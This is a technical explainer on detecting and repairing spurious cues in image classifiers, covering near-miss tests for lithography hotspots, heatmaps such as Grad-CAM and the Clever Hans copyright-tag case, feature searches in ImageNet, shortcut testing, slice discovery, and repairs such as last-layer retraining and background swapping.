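| Classifier and training set | Hotspots found (complete layouts) | False alarms (complete layouts) | Hotspots found (near-miss set) | False alarms (near-miss set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, original | 88.7 | 1.9 | 97.8 | 80.4 |
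| Support vector machine, with variants | 89.7 | 1.6 | 99.3 | 24.7 |
| Neural network, original | 89.7 | 1.3 | 99.1 | 61.0 |
| Neural network, with variants | 87.9 | 0.6 | 98.8 | 9.2 |

Training with the variants cut false alarms on near misses by more than two thirds and hardly reduced the share of hotspots found. On complete layouts, the classifiers trained with and without variants performed similarly, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the difference. Without variants, the support vector machine did poorly on near misses with all 546 combinations of settings the researchers tried.

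However, the near misses in the test came from the same program and known hotspots as the training variants, so the gain would probably be smaller on near misses of other hotspots or on ones drawn by engineers. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem with pasted buildings, where training on composites helped much more on other composites than on real images.

It is also unclear how often near misses occur in practice. Reddy, Xanthopoulos and Makris found none in their three complete layouts. They expect them because an earlier study found that commercial designs contain many more variations of a pattern than the designs used to develop a process. The 97% false-alarm rate is therefore not a forecast for a real chip. Suppose that 1% of a chip's harmless patterns are near misses, and that a classifier flags 97% of these and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate would be

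0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1%. That looks low, but about nine in ten of the false alarms would be near misses.

### A confound or a target learned too coarsely

A classifier that flags near misses may have learned the target too coarsely, like the one that mistook any cylinder for a uranium container. The cylindrical shape is part of what makes an object such a container, so it is not a confound. But the classifier may also have learned a confound in the surroundings, since a near miss keeps nearly everything in the clip the same and would be flagged for that reason too. Changing the surroundings distinguishes the two explanations, as the table shows.

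| What the classifier learned | Near miss in the same surroundings | Hotspot in new surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Leaves it alone | Flags it |
| The target, too coarsely | Flags it | Flags it |
| A confound in the surroundings | Flags it | Often misses it |

The hotspot results fit the coarse explanation best, and none of them requires a confound to explain it. A classifier that flags anything broadly resembling a known hotspot would raise false alarms on near misses and overlook hotspots unlike the known ones. It would also do well on ICCAD-2012, where density alone is nearly enough.

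These results don't rule out a confound. The distant hotspots may also have had unfamiliar surroundings. Harmless and harmful variants of one hotspot have similar surroundings, so a classifier can't use the surroundings to tell them apart. Training on variants should therefore help whether or not the classifier had relied on surroundings before. A more direct test would move known hotspots into new surroundings. Nearby shapes affect printing, so the developer would have to simulate each new clip and keep only those that are still hotspots.

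### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer classifiers do better on near misses than the two deep networks. Yan and colleagues describe a layout by the widths and heights of its shapes and of the gaps between them, and by which of these touch. They report a high detection rate with relatively few false alarms on the near-miss set, without training on simulated variants. Reddy, Madkour and Makris had thought it extremely difficult to prevent such false alarms without improving the training set, for instance by adding such variants. The newer result suggests that giving the classifier exact measurements can also help.

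Yan and colleagues also found that the near-miss set revealed weaknesses that the other sets didn't. When they removed the information about the shapes from the final stage of their classifier, results hardly changed on ICCAD-2012 or the first ICCAD-2019 test set, but became much worse on near misses. Progress on distant hotspots seems slower, since the new classifier did slightly worse than one from 2021 on the test set that contains them. Adding more versions of the training patterns, much like rotated or mirrored copies, made little difference on that set, perhaps because they contain no new kinds of hotspot.

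ICCAD-2019 is still used as a hard benchmark, but not everyone has adopted it. In *Lithography Hotspot Detection for Complex Non-Manhattan Layouts via Graph Neural Network*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it challenging and use it alongside four industrial collections whose layouts include slanted edges. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, whose paper compares its method with work from 2025, leave out ICCAD-2019 and test on ICCAD-2012 and a 2020 collection of vias, the vertical connections between wiring layers. *Automatic Layout Generation with Applications in Machine Learning Engine Evaluation* (2019) had already shown the limits of ICCAD-2012 by finding that classifiers with good results on it did worse on more complex via layouts.

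*Node2Node* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused parts of ICCAD-2012 to test whether classifiers can cope with a different manufacturing process. When a standard ResNet moved from a 32-nanometre process to a 28-nanometre one, it found 97.0% of the hotspots but flagged 62.2% of the harmless patterns. In the opposite direction, it found only 4.3% of the hotspots and flagged 1.3% of the harmless patterns. Unfamiliar patterns can therefore cause missed hotspots or false alarms. A new process also changes which patterns print badly, so these results measure more than unfamiliarity. The paper's own method uses a few labelled examples from the new process. Over six such transfers, it found 94.6% of hotspots on average, with 19.5% false alarms.

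### Adapting the tests to other layouts

A developer can combine a trivial baseline, near misses and distant cases for other kinds of layout. For example, a classifier might have to recognise Edge-Ring defects on wafer maps, where failed dies surround the whole edge. A trivial baseline would count the failed dies near the edge and flag every map above some threshold. If it scores about as well as the neural network, a high score on that test set doesn't show that the network can recognise a complete ring. A low baseline score shows only that this one rule isn't enough to score well, so it is worth trying several.

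To create a near miss, the developer can change failed dies to working ones along part of the ring until the defect counts as Edge-Loc under the labelling rules. The grid and the remaining failures stay the same. Other maps should get an equally large edit that leaves the label unchanged, such as a slightly thicker ring. Otherwise, a classifier could do well by treating every edited map as a near miss. If the developer also trains on near misses, those in the test should come from different original maps, and preferably from a different editing method.

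Natural near misses may be easier to find for altered receipts. A genuine receipt with a handwritten tip next to the total looks much like one on which somebody has changed the amount. If none of the genuine receipts in the training set have handwritten tips, the classifier may learn to flag any handwriting near the total.

Distant cases should be real examples of the target that look unlike those in training, such as rings of an unusual width or alterations made with a different tool. The developer should keep them separate from cases that are new only because of their template, which a split by template already covers. The results should include the share of targets found and the share of false alarms, since a classifier that flags everything would find every target. If the classifier does badly on distant cases, the developer can measure how far each new image is from the training examples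 and send the most distant ones to a person or a simulator.

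## Heatmaps, internal features and the search for unsuspected cues

A developer has to suspect a particular cue before testing for it by hiding a background, exchanging a template or drawing a near miss. Someone who has never thought about shop templates won't test for them. Several methods try to find cues the developer hasn't suspected by starting from the trained classifier. Some mark the pixels that contributed to a prediction, while others examine the numbers inside the network or group its mistakes.

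### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

A heatmap marks which pixels an explanation method credits with a prediction. Grad-CAM, a popular method, uses the feature maps in a late layer of a convolutional network. These are coarse grids, each recording how strongly one learned filter responded at each place in the image. Grad-CAM explains a score, such as the score for "cow", in four steps.

1. Calculate how much the score would change if each value in each feature map rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradient.
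2. Average the rates over each map k to get its weight, αₖ.
3. At each place in the grid, multiply every map's value by the map's weight and add up the products.
4. Set negative sums to zero, then stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at place (i, j), the result is

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose one filter responds to horns and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to grass and has a weight of 0.3. A place where the horn filter has a value of 2 and the grass filter has a value of 0 gets a heat value of 1.0. A place with 0 for horns and 4 for grass gets 1.2, so the heatmap is brighter over the grass than over the horns.

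Thousands of heatmaps are too many to inspect by eye, so Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, calculated what share of each heatmap's total lay inside a box that a separate program had drawn around the object. For a network with nine classes, the average share was 28% for snowboards and between 59% and 85% for the other eight classes. The snowboard heatmaps were brightest in the sky. The network still recognised 82% of snowboards, so its accuracy did not reveal this. The share also depends on the object's size, because a heatmap spread evenly over the picture would give any small object a low share.

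On the full ImageNet collection, the same check flagged the garden spider class, where only 11% of the heat was inside the box around the spider and most of it was on the web. Szandała and Maciejewski then put a deer's head on a picture of a web, and the network classified the combined image as the spider. But the check also flagged valleys and seashores, which have no object to draw a box around. It would miss a classifier that recognised taxis by their yellow paint, because the paint is inside the box.

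### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known discovery by heatmap is the one that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small patches. Both did well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures.)

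Their heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score itself among the pixels. It passes the score backwards through the layers and gives each value a share, called its relevance, in proportion to its contribution. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its value, they receive 4 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the score.

The neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the bottom left corner, where some pictures had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply, but the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari,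 the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions. Steinmann and colleagues recount that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could no longer answer when he couldn't see a face.

To search a whole collection, Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank the heatmaps to a common size and used a program to group similar ones. A person then examined the groups that stood out most clearly. The horse pictures formed four groups, with the heat on the horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on the tag in upright pictures, and on the tag in wide pictures. The split of the tag pictures into two groups suggests that the grouping depends on where the heat is. A cue whose position varies between pictures would probably be harder to find this way.

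The grouping also exposed a cue that the neural network was using, though the network had seemed sound. To make the pictures square, the researchers had filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, these strips were mostly plain blue sky, and the network used them to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing how they filled the strips strongly affected the network's output.

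### Heatmaps when the cue is unknown

These discoveries don't show how often heatmaps miss a cue or point to one that the classifier doesn't use. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted their own cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

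They then checked whether each network had learned the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network put in other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the cue's class. A network counted as confounded if more than 85% moved, and as clean if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class.

Four gradient-based methods produced heatmaps for both kinds of network. The researchers compared the heatmaps with a similarity index on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the range of scores across the four methods for the hospital tag.

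| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded network's heatmap for a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean network's heatmap for a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Confounded against clean network, untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The heatmaps marked the tag for both the confounded and the clean networks, so a developer who suspected the tag could have found apparent support in both cases. On dogs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for the confounded network and 0.76 for the clean one, so the heatmap pointed to the tag slightly more when the network wasn't using it. One likely reason is that a tag has sharp edges, which stand out in gradients whether or not the network uses them. For the blurred background, none of the methods worked reliably,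 even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The last row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and examines only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this developer. The figures are less clear, because three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The two networks' heatmaps did differ, but a developer normally has only one network and so can't make that comparison.

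This scenario is also harder than the horse case. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, ten random ones have an 89% chance of including at least one tag. If only one in a hundred had a tag, the chance would be about 10%. Heatmaps of random images are therefore more likely to reveal a common cue than a rare one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task, and its conclusions are more optimistic about the ability of some to detect unknown cues.

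Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not been warned about possible false cues gave the confounded network a median of 4 without any explanation and 3 with a heatmap. They gave the clean network a median of 4 in both cases. The heatmaps made them more cautious about the confounded network, but not enough to reject it. Participants who had been warned also gave it a median of 3 with a heatmap.

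The only median rating below 3 came from people who had received a warning and used concept activation. In this method, someone collects example images of a concept, such as stripes, and a program measures how strongly the class score responds to that concept inside the network. These participants' median ratings were 2 for the confounded network and 3 for the clean one. Concept activation also raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. But it can test only the concepts that somebody has thought to include, so it can't identify unsuspected cues either.

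### Heatmaps of layouts

In a photograph of a cow, heat on the grass is at least a hint that the classifier used the background, because the cow is somewhere else. But in a layout such as a wafer map or a receipt, the target and the confound can occupy the same pixels. If a heatmap of a wafer map is brightest around the rim, the classifier may have used either the ring of failed dies or the outline of the grid, which identifies the product. On a receipt, heat on the total could come from traces of an alteration or from the typeface and position that one shop always uses.

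A heatmap gives each place a single number, so it can't show whether the classifier responded to how the places are arranged. The dies in a scratch and the dies in a set of scattered failures may be equally bright, even if the classifier responded to the line in the first case and to the number of failures in the second. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) make the same point about photographs in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, where they note that Grad-CAM shows where the evidence is but not what the network has learned to represent.

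Even the location shown by a heatmap can mislead. With a standard ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so one cell may cover a whole line of a receipt or many dies. Information about a cue also spreads to other places in the later layers, as Wang and Lu found, so a bright cell over a damaged house may partly reflect its surroundings.

Grouping heatmaps could still help reveal whether a classifier relies on layout. If the heatmaps for altered receipts fall into one group per shop, the classifier may be relying on the shop's template. This is weak evidence, though, because a classifier that correctly examines the total would also produce one group per shop if every shop prints the total in a different place.

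### A search through ImageNet

Another way to find suspects is to examine the values inside the network. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this for all thousand classes of ImageNet. Their network calculates the score for a class by multiplying 2,048 values from its last hidden layer by weights and adding them up with a constant. For each class, the researchers applied principal component analysis to these weighted values, using the training images of that class. This splits the score into separate contributions:

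score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈

Each α corresponds to one way the images of a class differ. For hummingbirds, one component was large when the image contained a bird feeder, as about 15% of the training images did.

To find such components, the researchers took the 128 with the most variation in each class. For each one, a program altered a plain grey picture to raise that component as much as possible. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. For each of these, a person then looked at the picture, the five training images with the highest values for that component, and their heatmaps. If these consistently showed something other than the object, the person marked the component. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 misleading cues in 230 classes remained.

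To confirm examples, the researchers sorted nine million real photographs by the size of a component and looked for ones that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the pictures showed a bee on the feeder, and the networks still classified them as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also a class. This check needs no masks or pasted objects, so neither can distort the result.

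Neuhaus and colleagues also collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues and used them to compare networks. They measured the area under the curve, here the probability that a real picture of the class gets a higher score for that class than a picture with only the cue. The average was 0.63 for the network used in the search, 0.88 for a much more accurate one trained on the same images, and 0.92 for one that had first trained on a larger collection. Better networks therefore depended less on these cues but still used them. The researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it, so the scores don't estimate how often an ordinary feeder causes an error.

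The method finds differences within a class, so it can miss a cue that is the same in every image. If all the hummingbirds had been next to identical feeders, the feeder would have contributed mainly to the constant in the formula rather than to any component. The shampoo bottles with perfectly linked cameras come close to this case. The person judging the components also has to recognise that a picture shows the wrong thing, which is easy for a feeder, but few people would recognise the die grid of a particular product.

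### Hidden units in crop classifiers

Dalal and colleagues tried to describe hidden units automatically. They started from an earlier study in which networks trained on whole pictures of plants classified squares of 20 by 20 pixels, most of which showed little or none of the plant. Accuracy was well above chance in several collections, but chance was defined as one divided by the number of classes, so unequal class sizes explained part of the result.

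For the new study, they measured how strongly hidden units in four networks responded to these squares. They also measured each square's texture, edges and shape. A program then looked for a rule, such as a range of texture values, that separated the squares with a strong response from those with a weak one. The researchers tested each rule on squares they had kept out of the search. A rule passed if the difference in response was statistically significant and a square that fitted the rule had a stronger response than one that didn't in at least about two-thirds of comparisons.

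Of 48,013 combinations of a unit and a type of measure, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The share was 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deepest. The table compares each collection's share with the networks' accuracy on the small squares.

| Collection | Accuracy on squares, above chance | Combinations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 points | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 points | 22.0% |
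| Cassava | 13.6 points | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 points | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 points | 28.0% |

The values in the two columns don't consistently increase together. The Oxford flowers networks could classify almost nothing from the squares, yet more of their combinations passed than those of the Cassava or OpenSprayer networks. So the number of hidden units a program can describe doesn't show how much a classifier depends on the background. The researchers also point out that a link between a unit and a texture doesn't establish that the texture influences the prediction.

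### Readable but unused

A developer who suspects a particular cue can train a simple linear model to predict it from a network's hidden values, as Hermann and Lampinen did for colour and shape. If the model succeeds, the hidden values contain information about the cue, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network for chest X-rays calculates its score for fluid around the lungs as 3 × (brightness at the base of the lung) + 0 × (bone density). A linear model could probably estimate the patient's age from the bone density, but age would not affect the score through that value.

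Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, measured how far the information that can be read from a network can differ from the information it uses. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and then predicted age from the last hidden layer. The average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age. So the networks contained some information about age, although nobody had trained them to predict it.

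To find out whether the networks used age as a shortcut, the researchers trained 125 versions with a second output that predicted age. Positive values of one setting made age easier to read from the layers the two outputs shared, and negative values made it harder. For each version, they measured how well age could be read and how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms varied with age. If these rates consistently become more equal across ages as age becomes harder to read, the networks have probably been using age as a shortcut.

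Brown and colleagues checked the test on samples with a known link between age and fluid. In the original data, patients with fluid were on average about three years older than the others. The error in predicting age had a correlation of −0.22 with the variation in detection and false-alarm rates, a weak but statistically significant sign of a shortcut. When the researchers selectively dropped patients to widen the age gap to 11.2 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was no longer significant.

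They also compared networks trained on the two altered samples in which age was equally readable, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on the balanced sample and by 47% in those trained on the biased sample. Measuring readability alone would have missed this difference.

In another test, on photographs of skin, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, age was easy to read, and detection was much worse for older patients. These findings suggest a shortcut, but making age harder to read had no significant effect on the difference in detection. The researchers propose other causes, such as acne looking different in older people. The evidence against a shortcut is modest because the correlation was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays.

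Shortcut testing evaluates a training method rather than a single trained network, and it doesn't measure how strong the shortcut is. It requires each image to be labeled for the cue. For a classifier that detects altered receipts, the second output could predict the shop's template, and the developer would check whether false alarm rates become more equal across shops as the template becomes harder to predict from the network's internal features.

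### Grouping the mistakes

Slice discovery groups labelled images from outside the training set by their content and by the classifier's errors on them. To compare content, a program converts each image into a list of numbers, usually with a model such as CLIP. If many of the waterbirds in one group are misclassified and nearly all of them are in a forest, the classifier may be relying on the background. CLIP can also convert text into numbers, so a program can look for the phrase that best matches a group.

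Researchers test these methods on classifiers with a known false cue. The usual score, precision at 10, is the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the combination of label and context where the cue causes errors. The table gives results from *GH-ESD* (2025) for four methods. Domino groups images as described above, and FACTS first trains a network to rely more strongly on false cues. B2T looks for words that are common in captions of misclassified images, and LADDER uses a language model to propose explanations.

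| Method | Birds on land or water | Hair colour in portraits | Objects in several contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24–0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56–0.62 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32–0.54 |
| B2T | 0.92 | 0.64 | – |

The high scores on birds are less impressive than they look, because there are only two problem groups to find. On the last collection, NICO++, where the researchers linked objects with contexts in 75%, 90% or 95% of the training images, even FACTS was right for only about six images in ten. These scores also don't measure false alarms, since every classifier in the test had a problem to find.

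The images have to include exceptions to the link between cue and label, or there will be few errors to group. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which introduces a method for networks that first predict named concepts and then the label, notes that bird and background are not linked in the official validation set for the bird pictures. The cue is therefore much easier to find there than in ordinary held-out data, where exceptions are as rare as in training.

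A group of similar errors may also have a cause other than a confound. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) planted three kinds of fault in chest X-ray classifiers: a false link between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung, a shortage of side views of patients with an enlarged heart, and incorrect labels. All three can produce such a group, but only the first gives the classifier a false cue.

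A model trained on captioned photographs may also fail to distinguish one wafer grid layout from another, and nobody writes captions about these layouts. Sorting the errors by recorded product, lot or shop is simpler and probably more reliable.

### Letting language models name the cue

Newer methods use language models to describe suspected cues, sometimes without any labelled errors. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns. It generates pictures that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, has a vision-language model describe them, and ranks the descriptions by frequency. The image generator may draw waterbirds on water by default, which would make water look like a cue even if the classifier ignores it. Running the same search on a classifier trained on balanced data would measure how often this happens.

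Models that write captions also make mistakes. *SPELUNKA* (2026) analyses when these matter. Suppose a captioning model mentions an object in a share α of the pictures that contain it and in a share β of those that don't. On average, the share of captions that mention the object is

observed share = β + (α − β) × true share

Suppose feeders are in 50% of one set of pictures and 10% of another. If the detection rate α is 60% and the false-positive rate β is 5%, the observed shares are 32.5% and 10.5%. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 22 but keeps its direction, as it always does when α is larger than β.

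This argument assumes that the error rates are the same in both sets, but they may differ. A captioning model might mention water in 90% of the pictures that show a duck on water, but in only 60% of those that show a sparrow near water. If half the pictures of each bird contain water and β is 5%, the captions would mention water for 47.5% of the ducks and 32.5% of the sparrows, suggesting a link between species and water that doesn't exist in the pictures.

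The most useful test for false alarms comes from sound recordings. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained five classifiers on data in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They trained five more on data without the second sound. Four of the first five did significantly worse when the second sound was missing from the test, so they had learned the shortcut. The fifth, trained on recordings of dogs with ticking clocks, had not learned it.

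For each classifier, a program found the moments in a recording that mattered most to the prediction and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models described what remained, and a language model summarised the descriptions. A sound counted only if at least three of the six models reported it.

The method named three of the four learned shortcuts, of which one was laughter and two were speech. For the fourth, wind with birdsong, it reported only "continuous sound". It never named the planted sound for the five clean classifiers or for the one that had ignored the clock, but six cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 40%. For applause, the clean classifiers' lists also included a beep, crowd noise and an explosion. Many of the recordings did contain crowd noise, which might be another shortcut. The explosion was a burst of applause that the method misidentified.

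A developer can't tell from such a list which of these sounds the classifier uses. To find out, they could add crowd noise to recordings without applause and count how often the prediction changes to "applause", as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted tags. Other noise at the same volume would be a control. A cue suggested by a heatmap, a hidden unit or a group of errors is likewise unconfirmed until someone changes it and checks the prediction, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the tag onto the Ferrari.

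## Repairing the training sample to confirm the diagnosis

Pasting the tag onto the Ferrari showed that the horse classifier responded to the tag, but not how many of its errors the tag caused. To find out, a developer can break the link between cue and label in the training sample, retrain the classifier, and count its errors on real images where cue and label disagree. If the confound caused those errors, most of them should disappear. If they remain, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, provided that the repair broke the link and the network could learn the target. In the case of the damaged buildings, the diagnosis was incomplete because the street explained only some of the errors.

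### Collecting the missing combinations

The most direct repair is to collect the scenes that selection left out, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured how much this helps on Waterbirds, the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. When the background matched the bird in 100%, 95% or 50% of the training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, 73.8% and 91.9% respectively. Going from no exceptions to 5% added 35 points, and going from 5% to full balance added another 18.

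They also trained a network on birds against plain grey. When tested on birds with the backgrounds restored, it scored only 75.2% in its worst group, hardly better than the network trained with 5% exceptions. Its training images had no backgrounds, so it had no chance to learn to ignore them.

### Giving rare groups more weight

If new images are hard to get, the developer can give the existing exceptions more weight. In the Waterbirds training set, each of the 56 waterbirds on land needs about 62 times the weight of each of the 3,498 landbirds on land to give both groups the same total weight.

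The group-robust objective, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training. Instead of the average error over all images, it minimises the largest of the group averages:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

Here L₁ to L₄ are the average losses of the four groups, where loss is the measure of error used in training. If the loss is 0.1 for landbirds on land and 0.9 for waterbirds on land, the objective is 0.9, and reducing the loss for landbirds doesn't lower it.

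A large network can make this objective ineffective by memorising the 56 pictures, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is nothing left to correct. With ordinary settings, the group-robust objective raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but accuracy on the photographs of blond and dark-haired celebrities stayed at 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues made memorising harder with a much stronger penalty on large weights, the objective reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on the celebrity photographs. The gain needed both the objective and the penalty. The same penalty with standard training gave 21.3% and 37.8%, because a network that can't fit every picture fails on the rare ones first.

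Even with the penalty, accuracy on the smallest group of birds was 15.4 points lower in the test than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a tunable constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. When a repair fails, it helps to compare the rare group's accuracy in training and in the test. If it is near 100% in training and low in the test, the network has probably memorised the exceptions, and the failure is weak evidence for or against a confound.

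### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues repaired only the last layer, which combines the network's hidden values into scores, in three steps.

1. Train the network on the biased sample in the usual way.
2. Freeze all the other layers and discard the last one.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from every group.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The new layer can only reweight values that the frozen layers already compute, so this improvement shows that the network had already encoded the bird in a form that a linear rule can read. It also shows that the old last layer had given too much weight to the background. The network trained without any exceptions, which scored 38.4% in its worst group, also supports this, because it scored about 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with grey.

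The network was first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and may have learned some of this there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that showed an easy digit above a harder picture, where the picture determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the harder pictures almost as well as a network trained on those pictures alone. When the digit always agreed, this still worked if the harder pictures were of handwritten digits or clothing, but not if they were of cars and trucks.

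*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a clearer failure of last-layer retraining. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues, such as a coloured tint and a border, each matching the label 95% of the time. Training the whole network on pictures with the cues randomised gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, while retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%. The cues had caused the errors, but the frozen layers didn't encode the animal well enough to fix them. If last-layer retraining fails, the developer should retrain the whole network before rejecting the diagnosis.

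Successful retraining can also mislead. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers created the missing group by adding patches to malignant images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

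| Group | Before | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The gain of 21 points on malignant lesions without a patch doesn't by itself confirm the diagnosis. If the network had associated patches with benign lesions, adding one to malignant images should have lowered its accuracy, and it didn't. Either the added patches didn't resemble real ones, or the patch wasn't the main problem. The training set had 7.5 times as many benign images as malignant ones, and that alone could make a network miss malignant lesions. Retraining on equal numbers of each would make the new layer call more lesions malignant, which fits the loss of 17 points on benign lesions without a patch.

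After retraining, accuracy in both classes was higher on images with a patch than on images without one. The new layer may have learned to tell real patches, which appeared only in benign images, from added ones, which appeared only in malignant images. Le and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that some hidden units that strongly influenced the prediction still responded to patches. This evidence comes from heatmaps, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

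### Swapping backgrounds automatically

The repairs described so far need at least some exceptions. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, June 2026) describes a way to create them.

1. Divide a few hundred training images into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and mark by hand which patches contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours.
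2. Train a small network on these marks, and use it to separate object and background in all the training images.
3. Fill the hole in each background with a program that completes pictures.
4. During training, paste each object onto a randomly chosen background, with random changes of size, angle and position.

Nobody has to label the backgrounds. The program picks a class at random and then a background from that class, which breaks the link between class and background about as well as choosing by background type. The quality of the fill also matters little, since even filling the hole left by the bird with the picture's average colour lowered the score by only a few points. Marking too little of the bird lowered it much more, presumably because the leftover parts stayed in the background and still indicated the original bird's class.

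The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, after each repair. The exceptions are the 240 training pictures of birds in the wrong habitat. The last column gives the share of test predictions that changed when Alavi swapped the background, using exact outlines of the birds instead of a trained detector.

| Training | With exceptions (Roder and Schweighofer) | Without exceptions (Roder and Schweighofer) | With exceptions (Alavi) | Changed by a new background (Alavi) |
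|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9 | 33.4 | 74.1 | 13.1 |
| Group-robust objective | 82.2 | 27.6 | 86.3 | 9.6 |
| Last layer retrained | 90.7 | 15.1 | 92.2 | 8.4 |
| Backgrounds swapped | about 93 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 1.5 |

When the training sample had no exceptions (birds in the wrong habitat), reweighting and last-layer retraining did worse than standard training because they had no such examples to give weight to. Swapping lost almost nothing when the exceptions were absent. It is therefore especially useful for diagnosis, since the developer can keep all the real exceptions for the test.

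The repairs also differ in a way that worst-group accuracy doesn't show. In Alavi's comparison, retraining the last layer came within two points of swapping on that measure, but a new background still changed 8.4% of the retrained network's predictions, compared with 1.5% for swapping. The 1.5% makes swapping look somewhat better than it is, because that network had trained on the same kind of edit as the test used.

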